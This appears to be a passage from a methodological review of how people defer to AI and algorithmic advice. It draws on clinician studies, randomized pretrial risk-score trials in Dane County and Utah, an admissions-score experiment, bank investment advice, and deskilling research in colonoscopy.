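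Most people already know why they should pick up litter, so another possible explanation is that a bare recommendation reminds them of reasons they accept, and spelling those reasons out adds nothing. Comparing advice with and without reasons is more informative when the reasons are unfamiliar. On the science and logic questions that Jones and colleagues used, a conversation that gave reasons was far more persuasive than a single line naming the answer.

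Comparing AI answers given with and without reasons can therefore only partly separate deference from use of the evidence. If people move equally far in both cases, the researcher can rule out the stated reasons as the cause, but people may still have thought of reasons themselves. If they move further with reasons, pure copying can't explain the difference. But a long explanation may also impress people who don't follow it, so the researcher needs to test an equally long and fluent explanation that gives no real support.

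Pairing a right answer with bad reasons deals with that problem. Suppose a tool gives the correct hydropower figure, 58%, and cites the color of the country's flag as its reason. Anyone who moves to 58% has not been persuaded by the explanation. If people don't move, they must have read the explanation, so they aren't copying blindly. They may still be deferring, because absurd reasons give them grounds to distrust the source. A patient whose doctor recommends a drug because of the patient's star sign should doubt the doctor, even if the drug is the right one. Telling people that a separate program wrote the explanation would give them less reason to distrust the answer when the explanation is bad.

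Researchers can also ask people to explain their final judgments, as Recchia and colleagues did. One participant, who hadn't got far with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This participant openly deferred to the AI, which is reasonable for someone who knows that the tool is usually right. Participants also commonly wrote that they became more confident in GPT-4's answer when their research turned up nothing against it.

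A search that finds no sign of error can justify slightly more confidence in an answer. Suppose a tool is right on 75 of 100 questions, and research exposes 5 of its 25 mistakes without ever casting doubt on a right answer. The tool is right on 75 of the remaining 95 questions, so confidence in those answers should rise from 75% to 79%. Confidence in the 5 exposed mistakes should fall to zero, which brings average confidence in the 25 wrong answers down to about 63%. In the experiment, average confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose after the research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Part of the rise could also have come from people who had trusted GPT-4 less than its record justified and were correcting for that.

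Written explanations are good evidence of deference when people mention only the tool's reliability. They are weaker evidence that someone used the reasons, because people can repeat the tool's argument without having weighed it. Asking for an explanation may also make people check more carefully, so researchers should ask only a random subset of participants for one. A more demanding test is to change one of the facts afterwards. If a person says they settled on 58% because of the list of power stations, the researcher can tell them that the largest dam on the list has closed and ask for a new estimate. Someone who used the list should be able to say roughly how far the figure falls, whereas someone who only copied the total will have to guess.

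## Experts and real working conditions

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. A novice who copies a tool often has no better basis for an answer, so results from students and online workers may be a poor guide to how judges or surgeons behave. Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists, and Rosbach and colleagues studied pathologists, but the participants in both studies judged past cases, so their mistakes could not harm patients.

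### Four studies of clinicians

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reanalysed four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. The paper reports 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, although its descriptions of the four studies add up to only 314 clinicians. The endoscopy study supplied about 12,000 of the decisions. All four studies used online questionnaires and past cases. Only the X-ray study used a working AI model, and the other three simulated the AI.

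| | Endoscopy videos | Heart traces (ECG) | Knee MRI scans | Spine X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 21 | 12 | 7 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 80% | 70% | 80% | 78% |
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 81% | 79% | 71% | 72% |
| Diagnoses changed to match the AI's | 7% | 10% | 3% | 19% |
| Self-anchoring ratio | 1.90 | 0.96 | 6.94 | 0.20 |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
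| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The fourth row shows that clinicians had mostly reached the same diagnosis as the AI before seeing its answer, although the third row alone would suggest that they relied heavily on the AI in every study.

The self-anchoring ratio is roughly the number of times clinicians rejected correct advice for each time they accepted it. The automation bias ratio is roughly the number of times they accepted wrong advice for each time they rejected it. The influence index is the rise in agreement with the AI from the first diagnosis to the second, adjusted for chance. The adjustment matters when one answer is much more common than the other. If a doctor and an AI each answer "no lesion" for 90% of patients, they will agree on about 82% even if neither looks at the scans.

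In the endoscopy study, the two ratios imply that clinicians followed about 35% of correct advice and 18% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. The rates in Berger and colleagues' pooled data are almost the same, at 34% and 20%. Although most of the clinicians were specialists, they were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and they rejected most of both.

The radiologists reading knee scans rejected correct advice about seven times for every time they accepted it. Campagner and colleagues conclude that they overlooked good advice too often, and suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do. But the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI 80%. On yes-or-no questions, two judges with equal accuracy are each right in about half of their disagreements, so a radiologist who couldn't tell when the AI was right lost almost nothing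 by ignoring it. (The influence index of 0.00 is also doubtful, because the paper reports a positive index for every subgroup of these radiologists.)

Campagner and colleagues also use the cases that Schemmer and colleagues exclude, in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. They count the AI's influence as appropriate if both were right and the clinician became more confident, or if both were wrong and the clinician became less confident. Then they compare the total with what chance would produce. Three of the four studies scored below chance, the MRI study by a wide margin. However, the chance calculation assumes that confidence always goes up or down. A radiologist who is right and starts at the top of the six-point scale can't become more confident, and the scheme counts the case as a failure.

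The paper's finding that explanations made clinicians more resistant to correct advice also needs careful interpretation. In the ECG study, clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis, answered, and then saw an explanation, so anyone the diagnosis alone could persuade had already changed their answer. The cardiologist who wrote the explanations had also made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant on purpose, and clinicians were right to resist those.

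Experience made a clearer difference. In the ECG study, novices changed 25% of their answers after seeing the AI's diagnosis alone, and experts changed 6%.

### Wrong advice from a trusted tool

Dratsch and colleagues had tested the effect of experience more directly in 2023. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. The radiologists saw the suggestions from the start, so the results don't show how many of these mistakes they would have made alone.

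Clinicians can question a chatbot, which might help them catch its mistakes, but doctors who received planted errors still scored lower in a trial that Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025. After a 20-hour course on using AI, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the doctors who received the errors scored about 62% on the other three.

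The opposite problem appeared in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone, using prompts the researchers wrote, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors gained very little from a tool that outperformed them. Because the trial compared separate groups, it can't show whether they rejected GPT-4's answers or never asked it the right questions.

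### Assigning the tool by lot

Judges and doctors at work seldom record a provisional answer before they look at a tool, so researchers can't calculate a weight of advice or a switch rate. Instead, they can randomly choose, for each case, whether the decision-maker sees the tool's advice. The tool generates and stores its advice either way. If decisions match the advice more often when people saw it, the advice must have influenced some of those decisions.

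*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature, without paying, or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple risk score based on age and criminal history, leads to a recommendation for one or the other. The percentages in the table come from the trial's counts.

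| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Required it when the score recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Required it when the score recommended release | 15% | 11% |

The score made decisions harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, and the two changes cancelled out. This is why the second row suggests no effect, and why *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the score's average effect on decisions in this trial as negligible. The judge's agreement with the score's recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance. Without the score, the judge disagreed with its recommendation in about 30% of cases, so showing it removed nearly a fifth of the disagreements. That fraction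 is the closest equivalent to a switch rate in a trial with no initial judgments. It is a net figure, so a move toward the score in one case and a move away from it in another would cancel out.

### When half of the outcomes are missing

It is harder to find out whether the score made decisions better. A judge who releases someone eventually learns whether that person missed a court date or was arrested again. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects lenders, who never see whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

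Comparing rearrest rates among released people doesn't solve this problem, because a judge who releases only the safest tenth of arrestees will have a low rearrest rate despite requiring bail from many people who didn't need it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around this for trials that show the score at random. They can't count the errors in either group, but they can calculate the difference between the groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 arrestees:

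| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released and later rearrested | 140 | 125 |
| Released and not rearrested | 560 | 565 |
| Cash bail, so nobody knows | 300 | 310 |

Mistaken releases fell by 15. To count the unnecessary cash bail, let W be the number of people in each group who would have stayed out of trouble if released. W is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because the researchers formed them at random. Of these people, W − 560 had to pay bail when the score was hidden, and W − 565 had to when it was shown. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by 5 whatever W is, and the judge made 20 fewer errors in total.

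The method assumes that the score can affect what arrestees do only by changing the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if judges told arrestees their scores and this scared some of them into behaving.

In Dane County, the judge's error rate was the same with the score as without it. Always following the recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly because the score recommended cash bail for too many people who didn't need it. Giving the score little weight there was therefore not obviously a mistake.

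### A second court trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same score covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there made their first decision from files alone, without a hearing, so the arrestee could not know whether the judge had seen a score.

The Dane County score was harsher than the judge, but the Utah score was much more lenient than the judges. Without the score, Utah judges released 18.3% of people with no cash bail, and with it they released 23.6%. Their decisions matched the recommendation 42% of the time without the score and 48% with it, about the same increase as in Dane County. In both places the score moved decisions toward its recommendation, whether that was harsher or more lenient.

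Applying Ben-Michael and colleagues' arithmetic to the Utah figures gives a more favourable result than in Dane County. For every 1,000 arrestees, showing the score led to about 45 fewer unnecessary cash-bail decisions and about 8 more releases followed by a rearrest. Decisions therefore improved overall, unless a release followed by a rearrest is more than about five times as bad as unnecessary bail.

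Imai and colleagues argue that even this is incomplete because it covers only what people would do if released. Some people would be rearrested whether or not they had to pay bail, and some might be rearrested only because they had to pay it, perhaps after losing a job while in jail. A score that accounted for both possibilities could recommend bail only where it would prevent a crime.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The tools tested were simple formulas that used records the judge could often look up, so a more capable system might influence judges more.

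### Two scores for the same applicant

Researchers can measure the effect of seeing a score by showing it to some people and hiding it from others. To learn whether people follow the score's value, they need to give the same case different scores, but they can't ethically invent a bad score for a real person. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a selective American university. They trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a 1-to-10 scale. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw.

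Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of their two scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers were largely unaffected by which score they saw. But the uncertainty range extends to about 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the effect could be large enough to matter to borderline applicants.

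Good judgment would also produce a small effect here. The models had learned to imitate the university's past decisions using information in the application. Officers who had read the whole file, including recommendation letters that were not given to the models, had little to learn from the score. The experiment has no correct answers for who deserved a place, so it can measure how much the scores influenced officers but not whether that influence was justified.

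### Advice to bank customers

Field experiments can sometimes record initial judgments too. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. The researchers built a machine-learning model that gave advice on each loan, then showed it to bankers, who had the final say on each recommendation. The bankers changed the kind of advice but not its average quality.

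Customers visiting a branch then received money to invest. They made initial decisions, saw one of three kinds of advice, and made final decisions:

- advice from the AI alone
- advice from a banker working with the AI, described as such
- the same advice from a banker working with the AI, described as coming from a banker

Customers' final decisions were closer to the advice when a banker had worked with the AI than when the AI had advised alone, especially for riskier loans, and these customers earned more as a result. The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so telling customers that the banker had used AI had no detectable effect.

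The second and third groups saw identical advice, so the advice itself can't explain any difference between them. The first comparison is harder to interpret because the bankers had changed some of the recommendations, and customers may have found the changed ones more convincing. The researchers could have added a fourth group that saw the bankers' advice labelled as the AI's, but they thought it unethical to hide the bankers' role.

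Yang and colleagues concluded from a follow-up online experiment that customers responded mostly to the emotional reassurance of having a person involved, rather than to a belief that the advice was better. If so, much of the extra movement was deference to the banker. Customers benefited because the advice was sound, but the same reassurance would presumably have helped sell bad investments.

### People change as they use a tool

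Assigning advice by lot for each case leaves room for carry-over, because the same judge or doctor handles cases with and without the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 took this into account. They define four effects, which are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a doctor's accuracy depends on experience with the tool like this:

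| | Never used the tool before | Has used it for months |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 70% | 66% |
| With the tool | 80% | 77% |

- The immediate effect, from using the tool for the first time, is 10 points.
- The habituation effect is −3 points, perhaps because the doctor has stopped checking the tool's answers.
- The global effect, from always having the tool instead of never having it, is 7 points.
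- The skilling effect, from losing the tool after months of use, is −4 points.

A trial that switches the tool on and off at random for each patient would compare 77% with 66% and show a gain of 11 points. Only 7 of those points are a gain for the hospital, and the other 4 come from the doctor getting worse at working alone. Imai and colleagues looked for this kind of carry-over between cases in the Dane County trial and found none, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

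Wang and Baiocchi propose dividing the decision-makers into groups that always have the tool, never have it, start using it at different points in the trial, or stop using it at different points. This design needs many more doctors or judges than switching the tool on and off by case, but it can separate all four effects.

### Taking the tool away

Measuring performance after the tool is removed also helps separate learning from deference. People who learned from the advice should keep part of their gain. Those who only followed it should return to their original level, and those who stopped practising because the tool did the work may fall below it.

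In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers looked only at procedures done without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards.

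That is a large drop in a measure that matters to patients. But the study wasn't randomised, and the patients, the season or the clinics' routines may have changed between the two periods. The endoscopists may also have used AI on the patients most likely to have growths, leaving fewer to find in the rest.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 procedures. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

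| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group seems to have kept more than half of its gain. But the three members who found polyps least often in the first phase, before the AI was introduced, did 299 of the group's 678 procedures in that phase and only 56 of its 476 in the last, which raised the group's average. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which endoscopist did each procedure, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as before the AI (a ratio of 1.03). That ratio isn't adjusted for the patients, who were older in the last phase and so more likely to have polyps. The AI helped these endoscopists while it was on, but there is no good evidence that it taught them anything lasting.

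The experienced group did not clearly lose skill either. Its odds of finding a polyp after the AI were 0.93 times those before (uncertainty range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's ratio was 0.69, so the Norwegian data make a loss that big unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people go back to working alone.

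Some evidence suggests that doctors can learn from working with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who had trained without it, but the study used past records from only six people.

The Norwegian trial had no group that worked without AI throughout. By the last phase, its less experienced endoscopists were almost two years into the study on average, and trainees normally improve a good deal in that time. If a comparison group had improved while these endoscopists did not, the AI would have kept them from gaining skill, an effect the before-and-after figures can't show.
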